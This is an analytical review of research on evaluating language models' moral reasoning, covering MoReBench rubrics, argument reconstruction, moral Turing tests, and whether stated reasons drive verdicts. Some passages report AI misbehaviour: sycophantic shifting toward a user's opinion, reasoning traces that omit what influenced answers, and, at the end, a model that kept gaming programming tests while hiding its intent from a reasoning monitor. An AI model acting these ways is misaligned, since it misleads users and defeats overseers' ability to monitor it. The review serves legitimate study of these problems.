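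The judge's F1 of 76% is close to the 74.9% that the two experts reached with each other, according to the appendix. The experts' F1 is hard to reconcile with their kappa of 0.75. If two raters mark "met" equally often, macro-F1 equals (1 + κ)/2, so a kappa of 0.75 should give an F1 of about 87.5%, and an F1 of 74.9% implies a kappa of about 0.50. Chiu and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the lower kappa is right, experts agree only moderately on whether a text meets a criterion, and the judge agrees with an expert about as well as another expert would.

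Random marking errors largely cancel out over 500 scenarios with about 23 criteria each, but systematic errors do not. For example, if the judge is more generous to texts with headings and explicit lists, models that write this way will gain on every scenario.

To check the rubrics themselves, six experts wrote arguments of about 500 words for 30 scenarios at three levels of quality, from the reasoning of an average middle-school pupil to that of a trained philosopher. Scores differed significantly between levels. Five other experts then wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusion in each scenario. The two sets of high-quality arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, with no significant difference (p = 0.56).

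This is encouraging, because a rubric that favoured one side would again measure the verdict rather than the reasoning. But with only 30 scenarios, the test could easily miss a bias of several points. It would also miss rubrics that favour one side in some scenarios and the other side elsewhere, since these biases would cancel out in the average.

### What the models scored

Chiu and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They scored each model's reasoning trace and its final reply separately. The table gives the average share of criteria that the models satisfied:

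| Dimension | Share of all criteria | Reasoning traces | Final replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | 38.6% | 52.7% | 68.9% |
| Clear process | 13.1% | 53.6% | 72.1% |
| Logical process | 24.2% | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| Helpful outcome | 16.1% | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| Harmless outcome | 7.9% | 81.1% | 85.1% |

The paper's text gives lower averages for the traces than its table does, such as 41.5% for logical process and 77.5% for harmless outcomes. The table's figures are more reliable because they match the results for the individual models. They also agree with a later account from the company Scale AI, where some of the team worked. That account, *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), puts harmless outcomes at over 80% and logical process at under half.

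Handoko and colleagues conclude that models avoid harm but may reason illogically. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the two are scored differently. In the expedition rubric, both criteria for harmless outcomes have negative weights, and one of them penalises leaving the sick climber behind with a friend. A model satisfies such a criterion by not writing what it penalises, so even an empty reply would do well. To satisfy a criterion for logical process, the model has to state a particular connection, such as that illness in the strongest climber may signal danger for the others.

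Zhu and Lazar point out that without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether meeting 60% of a rubric is better or worse than a person would do. The 30 scenarios with expert arguments allow a rough comparison. Arguments that experts wrote to a philosopher's standard scored 53 to 55, while the models' final replies averaged 72. Length does not fully explain the gap, because Claude Sonnet 4 scored 63 with replies of about 2,100 characters, shorter than a typical 500-word essay. The experts had no list to work through and may have developed a few points in depth. If so, the rubric undervalues that kind of reasoning. The size of the gap is also uncertain because the models and the experts worked on different numbers of scenarios.

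### Traces and final replies

Reasoning traces scored an average of 55.0 across the 14 models, and final replies averaged 72.3. The gap was more than twice as large for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 36.1 for its traces and 74.3 for its replies. Taken at face value, Gemini's scores would mean that it reasoned badly and then wrote good answers.

A more likely explanation is that the judge saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, which Chiu and colleagues say is usual for closed models. In the chess scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary describes the model as analysing the effects on students, parents and coaches, but includes little about what those effects are. The judge therefore marked it down for not connecting weaker thinking with worse tournament results. Handoko and colleagues worry that summaries can make reasoning look tidier than it was, but in Gemini's case the summary seems to have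 left out content that would have earned points.

The three Gemini models account for much of the overall gap. Their traces scored 36 points below their replies on average. The gap was about 13 points for the six open models, whose actual traces were available, and about 11 for the other closed models. So replies scored higher even where the trace was complete. Models may leave more unstated in a trace, which can serve as notes, than in a reply written for a reader.

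Models with better traces did not reliably write better replies. The correlation between trace and reply scores was 0.21 for the regular scores and 0.47 for the length-corrected scores. Neither was significant with 14 models. Researchers who want to know what advice a user would receive should therefore score the reply.

### Other benchmarks and moral theories

Chiu and colleagues also compared the scores with four well-known benchmarks of user preferences, general knowledge and reasoning, mathematics, and programming. For traces, the correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22. Handoko and colleagues take this as evidence that moral reasoning is a distinct ability.

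Fourteen models are too few to support that conclusion. An observed correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true correlation of nearly 0.7. The summaries also distort the comparison, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in mathematics and programming but received a very low trace score. The correlations for final replies reached 0.43.

The finding that larger models did not outscore smaller ones from the same family has a similar weakness. GPT-oss-20b's traces scored 57.7 and GPT-oss-120b's scored 50.8, but the smaller model's traces were almost twice as long. After the length correction, the larger model scored 39.9 and the smaller one 24.7.

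A separate set of 150 scenarios, MoReBench-Theory, tested whether models can reason within a given moral theory. The prompt defined the theory, and the experts wrote rubrics to match. Traces scored highest for Kantian deontology (65.9) and act utilitarianism (64.8), and lowest for virtue ethics (58.0) and contractarianism (56.7). Chiu and colleagues suggest that the first two theories may be more common in academic texts. But each theory had its own 30 scenarios, and the statistical test compared only the models' averages. Virtue ethics may have scored lower because its rubrics were harder to satisfy.

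### Asking models to write the rubric

In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar argued that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. The experts had written lists of everything a good analysis should consider, while the models had written a single answer. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the experts' task. For 100 of the scenarios, each model wrote its own rubric, and GPT-oss-120b checked whether the point of every human criterion appeared somewhere in it. The results use the same weights as the benchmark:

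| Model | Human rubric covered by the model's rubric | Score of its open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

On negative criteria, an open-ended answer gets credit for avoiding a fault, but a rubric gets credit only if it names the fault. High scores are therefore harder to get in the first column, which covers rubrics, so this difference cannot explain why the figures there are higher.

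The frontier models' results support part of the argument. A good adviser would not tell the nurse everything that could matter, so a model may leave out considerations it could list if asked.

The small models' results are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B covered more of the human rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its open-ended answers scored 18 points lower. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have enough moral knowledge and lack only the ability to organise it. Alternatively, the coverage test may be too easy. A model with three billion parameters scored 81% on it, so a much stronger model's score of 89% is weak evidence of its skill.

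Longer lists make it easier to cover the human criteria. In one sample of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per scenario and the experts about 23. General entries also help, because an entry such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" could match many different human criteria. To measure how much general entries matter, researchers could compare the human criteria for the nurse's case with a rubric that the model wrote for the Himalayan expedition. If that rubric still covered half of them, much of the 81% to 89% coverage would come from general entries.

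Zhu and Lazar found much lower coverage with a stricter comparison. They compared the texts with embeddings across all 500 scenarios, and 46.5% of the human points had no close match in the models' rubrics. Embeddings are sensitive to wording and can fail to match two sentences that make the same point, so this figure probably overstates what the models left out. The true coverage may lie between the two results.

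Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only the models or only the experts made. In 100 scenarios where the experts' lists seemed most distinctive, 11 models made 5,748 such points and the experts made 2,542, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. But 2,559 of the models' points were about what Zhu and Lazar call practical wisdom or framing, such as suggesting workable steps or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Another 829 were about uncertainty and the limits of one's own perspective. Without these two groups, the ratio falls to about 1.4 to 1, and the experts made slightly more of the points about consequences, harms and benefits. Most of the models' extra points would fit almost any dilemma, though practical advice can still be valuable.

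### Rewriting the human criteria

Strong models scored only about 70 in their open-ended answers, which coverage alone could not explain. Zhu and Lazar suspected that the scores were low partly because of how the human criteria were worded. Across 100 scenarios and 11 models, they collected 5,181 pairs in which a human criterion and a model-written one made the same or a similar point. They checked the same answer against both criteria in each pair. The answers met the human criteria 81.4% of the time and the model-written ones 89.4%.

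In one scenario, a student wants to take a German shepherd to college. The human criterion requires the answer to honestly assess whether a small dormitory room is suitable and humane for a large dog. The model's version requires only that the answer consider the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit it. GPT-5.4's answer failed the human criterion but met the model's.

Zhu and Lazar then applied the generality rule. GPT-5.4 reviewed all 11,450 criteria for the public scenarios and proposed a new version of each one it found too narrow, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the proposals. The two models rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models on the same answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

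In the nurse's case, a narrow criterion might be "Explains that the hospital could change the drug's label if it learned of the error". Many good answers would never mention labels, and this criterion would penalise them for choosing a different example. Zhu and Lazar are right that such a penalty is weak evidence about an answer's moral reasoning. A more general criterion would be "Considers how reporting could prevent later errors".

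The number of criteria that break the rule is less certain, because GPT-5.4 was the strictest of three models that Zhu and Lazar compared on a sample. All three rejected 23.8% of the human-written criteria and 5.8% of the model-written ones. The human-written criteria did worse under every judge, but if only those that all three rejected had been rewritten, the gain might have been closer to 10 points than 18. The judges were all language models, which may rate criteria in a familiar style as clearer.

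The rewriting may also have removed difficulty that belonged in the test. Another pair of criteria concerns a research leader deciding whether to retract a paper. The human criterion requires the answer to consider the legal consequences and explain how they affect the reasoning, while the model's criterion only requires it to acknowledge the legal risks. An answer from DeepSeek V3.2 met the model's criterion but not the human one, because it listed the legal risks without weighing them in reaching its conclusion.

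On the rewritten criteria, five models that Zhu and Lazar examined more closely scored between 94 and 97, up from between 52 and 59. Even Gemma 3 4B, a small model, rose to 89.0 on the whole benchmark, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9. A test that nearly every model passes can show that they meet a basic standard, but it can hardly show which of them reason well.

Zhu and Lazar do not report how the expert arguments at three levels of quality score on the rewritten rubrics. That comparison could help to show whether the new wording removed only arbitrary demands. It would have done so if the weak arguments still scored far below the good ones, but if all three levels scored around 90, the rubrics would no longer separate good arguments from weak ones.

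Zhu and Lazar's experiments show that a low score on MoReBench is poor evidence of bad moral reasoning. The experiments provide less support for the claim that models weigh considerations well. Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics of this kind cannot establish whether a recommendation follows from the preceding argument, and they want people and models to do the same analysis in future tests.

### Reconstructing an argument

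A rubric gives points for separate items, so an answer can score well even if its parts do not form an argument. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested the connections between parts directly. They took arguments from three *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. A language model rewrote each argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, and a reviewer removed about a third of the rewritten arguments as unfaithful, invalid or trivial.

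A *forward* question gives the model an argument's premises and requires it to find the conclusion, while a *backward* question gives it the conclusion and requires it to find the premises. One argument has three premises: false beliefs are bad in themselves, even if they cause no pain; deception and broken promises cause or attempt to cause false beliefs; and causing something bad in itself is wrong unless a stronger reason overrides it. The conclusion is that deception and promise-breaking are wrong even when they cause no pain.

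A model judge compared each answer with the reference argument and calculated F1 from precision (the share of the answer's claims that match the reference) and recall (the share of the reference that the answer covers). Long lists that score well on a rubric get a lower F1 because their extra claims reduce precision. If the reference has one conclusion and an answer offers four, including the right one, recall is 1 but precision is 0.25, so F1 is 0.4.

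Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. All of them scored higher on backward questions than on forward ones, by about 0.08 on average. Kierans and colleagues read the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.5 to find out why the scores were low. The model engaged with the arguments, but it often listed too many conclusions or stated a more general claim than the reference did. It also split conclusions in two. An answer that listed "deception is wrong" and "breaking promises is wrong" separately could score zero, because neither half matched the full sentence.

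Follow-up experiments with five newer models tested how much the format mattered:

| Change to the task | Effect on F1 |
|---|---|
| Stating how many premises to find | Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.66, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.49 to 0.67 |
| Asking for only the most likely conclusion | GPT-5.1 reached 0.67, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 0.20 |
| Explaining what counts as an argument | Three models gained 0.07 to 0.11 with the theory named, Gemini 3.1 Pro did not change |
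| Removing the source text from forward questions | Little loss, and gains of 0.13 to 0.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro |

All five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 when each was given its best format. This range is optimistic because Kierans and colleagues picked each model's best format after seeing the results. When they instead told every model how precision and recall affected its grade, and gave the number of premises for backward questions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. GPT-5.1 still led by about 0.09, mainly because it did better on forward questions. Format therefore explains much, but perhaps not all, of the original result.

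In the experiment without the source text, the models reconstructed the arguments about as well as they did with it, probably because they had learned these famous arguments in training. Applying a principle to the nurse's case would require more than remembering how philosophers defend it. New arguments written by people for the test would be a better measure.

The reference answers and the judge also have weaknesses. One model produced all the reference arguments, so they may reflect its reading of the articles. The judge, which the researchers chose using answers from just two models, agreed only moderately with a human marker (κ of about 0.52). There are no human scores to compare with yet, so nobody knows whether 0.66 is good.

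### When people are the judges

People can judge how well a whole argument holds together, which is hard to capture with a checklist or a reference answer, but their ratings may also reflect who they think wrote it. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 US adults ten pairs of passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a person wrote the other.

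The participants first compared the passages without knowing that a computer had written any of them, so that their opinions about AI would not affect the ratings. They rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. Once they learned that a computer had written one passage in each pair, they identified it more often than they would have by guessing. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized the computer's passages by their apparent quality.

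The human passages came from university undergraduates, so the result does not show that GPT-4 reasoned better than a careful or experienced person. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published response to the study, attributes the higher ratings to style. A fluent passage may seem wiser than a clumsy one even if both give the same reasons.

Results differ when people suspect a machine wrote the text. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked participants to read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, guess whether a person or a language model had written each one, and say whether they agreed with it. Participants guessed better than chance, but were right less than 75% of the time.

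Overall, the participants did not prefer the human-written texts, and they favoured the machine-written ones in especially hard moral scenarios. But they agreed less often with a text if they believed it came from a machine, whether or not it did. Length, typing errors and the use of "I" influenced both their guesses about the source and their agreement. Words associated with weighing harms and benefits, such as "lives" and "save", also influenced both. The participants tended to disagree with that kind of reasoning, possibly because they expected it from an AI.

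The link between belief and agreement could arise because people reject justifications they think a machine wrote, or because they decide a machine wrote the ones they find objectionable. Garcia and colleagues mention motivated belief as an influence. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly splitting readers into two groups, showing both the same advice to the nurse, and telling one group that a person wrote it and the other that an AI did. Any difference in agreement beyond chance would then come from the label.

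Even without such a bias, a reader's agreement with an argument is a poor measure of its quality. A reader who thinks the nurse should protect the colleague may reject an excellent argument for reporting the error and accept a weak one for staying silent. Researchers can reduce this problem by having raters compare arguments for the same conclusion or asking them which relevant considerations are missing from an argument.

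## Testing whether the stated reasons drive the verdict

A reply to the nurse can satisfy a rubric and persuade its readers without showing how the model reached its verdict. The model may settle on "report it" first and then write an argument to match. Or it may write the argument first but would have recommended reporting regardless of the argument. In either case, the explanation could be sound moral reasoning and still be a poor guide to what the model will advise the next nurse.

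### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes *moral performance* from *moral competence*. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, but it is competent only if it produces them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model that advises the nurse to report the error only because such stories usually end that way performs well without being competent.

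UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, describes three obstacles to testing for competence. One is that models learn from so much text that they have probably seen the standard test questions and expert commentary on them, so a good answer may be an imitation. Haas and colleagues therefore want new cases that can't have been in a model's training data. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a very unusual family relationship.

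Morality also depends on context in ways that are hard to list. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model has to recognize which facts matter morally. Finally, norms vary between cultures, and better-designed questions cannot remove that difficulty. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may take a global effort.

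Their proposal combines adversarial tests, meant to expose answers that only look competent, with confirmatory tests, meant to find positive evidence of competence. For example, a researcher can write a question with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not, and check which replacements change the answer. May does not believe that current models are morally competent, but this is an opinion, since May's main complaint is that adequate tests don't exist yet.

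Researchers have rarely tested whether a model's stated reasons drive its verdict. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models, found in searches that ended in July 2025. In 33 of them the researchers asked models to justify their verdicts, and in 27 they assessed the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether the verdicts were actually based on the justifications. Snoswell and colleagues argue that a justification is valuable only if the model would treat the same consideration as equally binding in similar cases. For example, if a model tells one nurse that patient safety decides the matter, other nurses should be able to rely on it to give patient safety the same weight in similar cases.

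### Reasons before and after the choice

A simple way to look for after-the-fact explanations is to change when the model explains its choice. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, did this with 640 versions of the self-driving car dilemma. Each version had two groups of one to five people, and the groups differed in age, gender, fitness or social status. Models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families either reasoned step by step and then chose whom to save, or chose first and then gave their reasoning. Most models answered each version five times.

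After reading about 100 replies, the researchers listed 16 types of reason. They classed eight as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or saving the people with the longest lives ahead of them. They classed the other eight as deontological, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the reasons in each reply, with an F1 of 0.82 against human labels on a sample.

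| | Reasons before the choice | Reasons after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share minus deontological share | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Consequentialist share of all reasons | 52.6% | 61.5% |
| Score for saving the larger group (0 = never, 1 = always) | 0.792 | 0.641 |

The second row follows from the first because every reason belongs to one of the two classes. On average, consequentialist reasons were slightly in the majority even when the reasoning came before the choice, which doesn't support Samway and colleagues' summary that reasoning first tends to favour deontological principles. The average share of consequentialist reasons was higher when the explanation came after the choice.

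The last row shows that the order changed the choices as well as the reasons, which makes the shift harder to interpret. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model forced to choose at once relies on learned associations with the people described, and then constructs a justification. This is plausible, but the reasons could also differ because the choices they explain differ. Comparing only the cases where a model chose the same group both times would rule out that possibility.

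Models saved more people when they gave fewer consequentialist reasons, and the way reasons are labeled partly explains this. Models that appealed more often to the equal value of all lives tended to save the larger group, but that appeal counts as deontological.

Samway and colleagues also found that reasons given before the choice correlated more strongly with the score for saving the larger group than reasons given afterwards. They take this as a sign that the earlier reasoning is more faithful to how the model decides, but note that they can't establish cause. Because the correlations compare whole models, they show that models which often mention the number of lives also tend to save more lives, but not that mentioning it changed any particular choice.

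The pattern may also differ in models trained to reason before they answer. Samway and colleagues compared six of these with similar ordinary models that had to reason step by step, and five of the six gave a larger share of consequentialist reasons than their counterparts. For instance, the difference between the two shares was 0.18 in QwQ 32B and −0.09 in Qwen 2.5 32B. A high share of consequentialist reasons is therefore no evidence that a model wrote its explanation after deciding.

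### Ways to test a stated reason

To find out whether a reason matters to the verdict, researchers have to change something and see what follows. Suppose a model advises the nurse to report the error because a later patient could get the same wrong dose. There are at least four things to try:

| Test | In the nurse's case | Result that would support the stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change a fact the model cited | No later patient can get this dose | The model recommends reporting less often |
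| Change an irrelevant fact | The error happened on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | The verdict stays the same |
| Edit the written reasoning | Delete the passage about later patients | The model recommends reporting less often |
| Repeat the question | Ask 20 times in new conversations | The same main reason keeps coming back |

The edit in the first test should remove only one reason. If the researcher writes that the colleague retired the next day, the colleague can't repeat the error, which removes a reason for reporting. But the colleague also has no job to lose, which removes a reason for silence, and the two effects may cancel. It would be better to write that the hospital stopped using the drug the next day for unrelated reasons.

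Suppose the model recommended reporting in 90% of replies to the original case. With the edited case, the researcher might see one of these results (the figures are invented):

| Replies recommending "report" | Main reason now given | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Various | The risk to later patients had a large effect on the verdict |
| 90% | Nurses have a duty to report errors | The duty was enough by itself, or the first explanation left out what decided the matter |
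| 90% | A later patient could get the same dose | The explanation does not respond to the facts of the case |

The irrelevant edit is a control. If moving the error to a Tuesday lowers the share from 90% to 88%, then two points of the fall from 90% to 40% could come from any change in the text, and the drug's withdrawal accounts for the other 48.

An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret, because either of two reasons may be enough to produce it. To check, the researcher can also remove the duty, for example by stating that the hospital does not require staff to report harmless errors. If the share stays near 90% when either reason is removed alone but drops to 30% when both are removed, the model's first explanation was true but incomplete, rather than a rationalisation.

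Even a large drop doesn't prove that the written explanation did any work. The risk to later patients could influence the verdict and also, separately, lead the model to write about later patients. To test the writing, the researcher has to keep the case fixed and change the reasoning. If r is the original text and r′ the same text without the passage on later patients, the effect of the passage is

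P(report | case, r) − P(report | case, r′)

Researchers can measure this in two ways. They can make the model answer as soon as the edited text ends, which shows how much the answer depends on that text. Or they can let the model continue reasoning, in which case it can mention later patients again and reach the same verdict. A small effect in the second version therefore doesn't mean that the consideration was unimportant. Both versions require inserting text into the model's reasoning, which isn't possible if a company shows only a summary of it.

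### When a relevant fact changes

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made small edits that changed the moral meaning of 30 short scenarios, sometimes by altering a single letter. They asked 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the edited versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both. GPT-4o-mini often gave nearly the same rating when people did not:

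| Original and edited version | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" / "to shave him" | −2.94 / +0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 / −1.35 | +3.86 / +3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / +1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |

Across the 30 scenarios, the average rating moved by 2.20 points for people, 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B. Centaur, the psychology-trained version of Llama, moved by 1.25. On the original scenarios, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more, so near-perfect agreement with people on familiar cases was very weak evidence of which facts the models were responding to.

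The instructions said that surprising words were not errors, so the models should not have read "shave" as "shame". But some edits were strange. One replaced an elderly neighbour trying to reach a lift with an elderly mosquito, and it isn't obvious how much that should change a rating. All four models are also old. Schröder and colleagues collected ratings without explanations, so they tested whether verdicts respond to relevant facts, but not whether they respond to the facts a model cites as important.

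### When an irrelevant detail changes

A competent model should also give the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short pieces of emotional or neutral text before moral questions. These texts described, for example, a picnic (pleasant), getting ready for work (neutral) or a bad smell (unpleasant). They tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models with three to four billion parameters, and measured how the probabilities of the answers changed.

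In the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, the probability of choosing a given action moved by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. In the clear scenarios, unpleasant texts lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the better action by about 30 points. GPT-4.1's probabilities consistently moved less than those of the small models.

Most of Llama's 30-point drop probably came from adding any text at all, rather than from the text's emotional content. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered the probability of the better action by at most 9 points in any model. Emotional content mattered far more on Norm Bank, a collection of everyday situations, where unpleasant texts raised the small Gemma model's probability of calling an action wrong by 53 points compared with neutral texts. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*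 (2026), a study of seven models, also found that inducing emotions shifted judgments, with larger shifts in smaller models.

Shaw and colleagues also collected written reasons for 250 Reddit conflicts. The irrelevant texts changed the probability of some verdicts by as much as 28 points on average, but the moral values in the reasons did not vary significantly. This suggests that something outside the stated reasons influenced the verdicts, but does not establish it, because the classifier measured five broad values, such as fairness and loyalty, and a model can appeal to fairness whether or not it blames the narrator.

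Having Qwen3-4B reason before answering did not substantially reduce the effect in clear scenarios. One trace discussed whether an earlier experience with an untidy roommate had put the user in a bad mood, and what the user was therefore likely to do. This showed the irrelevant detail entering the reasoning. It also suggests that the model was partly predicting how a person would behave instead of judging what they should do.

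### Considerations, order and the user's opinion

Larger and newer models do better with irrelevant details. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each conversation, a simulated user described one of 200 dilemmas from MoReBench, raised one point for an action and one against it, and then asked what to do. A judge model placed the advice on a scale from −1 (definitely do not do it) to +1 (definitely do it). Its labels exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time, while the raters matched each other 94% of the time.

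An irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather, left the average advice unchanged in all four models. A new relevant fact changed it, by as much as 0.66 points in everyday dilemmas. Claude was the least responsive. In dilemmas about AI agents, new facts in favour of an action moved its advice by only 0.15 points on average, though it still responded to facts against acting. Its stated reasons may matter less in those cases, or a stronger argument may be needed before it recommends a risky action. Another language model wrote the new facts, and Tennant and colleagues did not check whether those for and against were equally persuasive.

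How the considerations were presented affected the advice of all four models. Reversing the order of the two considerations switched the advice between acting and not acting in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. The advice tended to follow whichever consideration came last, but this tendency was significant only when the user raised the considerations in separate messages. Presenting them separately rather than together changed the advice in 10% to 24% of cases.

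Tennant and colleagues compare this to claiming that 3 + 1 is 4 but 1 + 3 is 5. The comparison is too strong for a close dilemma, where a slight influence can decide between two defensible answers. Each conversation ran only once. The researchers set the temperature to 0, but hosted models can still vary at that setting, so some of the switches might have occurred even if the same conversation had been repeated unchanged. Random variation can't explain why the last consideration had more influence, though. In a real conversation, a user may leave the most important worry until the end, so a model could reasonably give it more weight.

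The researchers also had some users begin by giving their own opinion of what they should do. GPT and both Gemini models moved towards the user's opinion by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, and Claude did not move significantly. The effect is small compared with the effect of new facts, but an opinion alone gives a model no new reason to act.

A judge model also flagged more language justifying the user's preferred course when the user had stated one. Tennant and colleagues call this *moral deliberative sycophancy*, meaning that the model adapts its arguments as well as its verdict to the user's opinion. Such language was most common in the reply straight after the user gave an opinion. Any adviser would discuss the opinion at that point, so some of the flagged passages may be ordinary engagement with it. A better test would pose the same nurse's question as a user who wants to report and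 as one who wants to stay silent, then check whether the model weighs the same consideration differently.

Similarly, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changing the point of view in Reddit posts changed almost a quarter of the verdicts. Current models seem good at ignoring obviously irrelevant details, but the way a user tells the story still affects the advice.

### Whether the same reasons come back

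If a model gives a different main reason every time, at most some of its explanations can be complete. Researchers can measure this by repeating a question and coding the main reason in each reply. Suppose a model recommends reporting the error in all of 20 replies and gives patient safety as its main reason in 12, the duty to report in five and honesty towards the patient in three. The chance that two random replies share a main reason is

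0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445

The verdict is perfectly stable, but the main reason matches less than half the time. The model might have three sufficient reasons and mention them in varying order, or it might reach the verdict first and then pick any respectable reason. Changing the facts, as in the drug example, could help decide between these explanations. Even a perfectly stable reason would not prove that the reason drives the verdict, because a model can repeat the same rationalisation.

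In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) set out to test how stable models' explanations are. They gave 90 short descriptions of moral violations to GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V3, five times each within five hours. The models rated how wrong each act was and justified the rating in one sentence.

Oliver and colleagues report reliability only for the ratings, using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated ratings of the same acts agree perfectly and near 0 when they agree no more than ratings of different acts. It ranged from 0.51 for Gemini to 0.77 for GPT-4. They report no comparison of a model's justifications across rounds, although the abstract describes the study as measuring the reliability of explanations.

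They did measure whether each justification mentioned the kind of value that the violation was meant to involve. It did so in 62% of cases for Gemini and Claude and 76% for DeepSeek and Grok. A model could pass this check in every round with different reasons or fail every time with the same one, so the check doesn't show whether its reasons were consistent. Comparing the five justifications each model produced for every act could answer the original question.

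### What a trace leaves out

MoReBench scores a reasoning trace by how many relevant points it contains. This score doesn't show whether those points affected the model's answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning leaves out things that influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions outside ethics and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates may differ for current ones.

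The same design would work for moral advice. The researcher could add "My manager thinks I should let it go" to the nurse's message. Suppose this changes the verdict from "report" to "stay silent" in 20 out of 100 conversations, and the trace mentions the manager in five of those 20, a disclosure rate of 25%. Some verdicts would change even without the remark, so the researcher also needs to repeat the original question. If five verdicts in 100 change on the repeat, the remark probably caused only about 15 of the 20 changes, and the researcher can't tell which ones.

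### Prediction without a full explanation

A trace that leaves out some causes of a model's advice can still be useful to someone who relies on that advice, as long as the trace helps them predict what the model will do. Samway and colleagues found stronger correlations for reasoning before the choice, which is some evidence that traces can help predict a model's behavior.

But a reason can predict the verdict without causing it. Suppose that 50 of 100 traces about the nurse mention that the colleague could lose their job, and 40 of these end in advice to stay silent. Only five of the other 50 do. Without the traces, the best guess is always "report", which is right 55 times. Guessing "stay silent" when the trace mentions the job and "report" otherwise is right 85 times (40 + 45). The researcher then deletes the sentences about the job and lets the model finish its answer. If it still advises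 silence in 38 of the 50 cases, those sentences predicted the verdict well but had little effect on it.

Being right 85 times in 100 may be good enough for a hospital that wants to flag doubtful advice. A developer who wanted the model to give less weight to the colleague's job would need to know more, because training the model not to mention the job might barely change its advice.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. They penalised it when a second model found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often, but its reasoning no longer showed the intention to cheat. The tasks did not involve moral judgements,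 but penalising moral reasoning that sounds bad could have the same effect. Even if a model's reasoning predicted its advice before such training, it might not afterwards, so researchers would have to test the link again.
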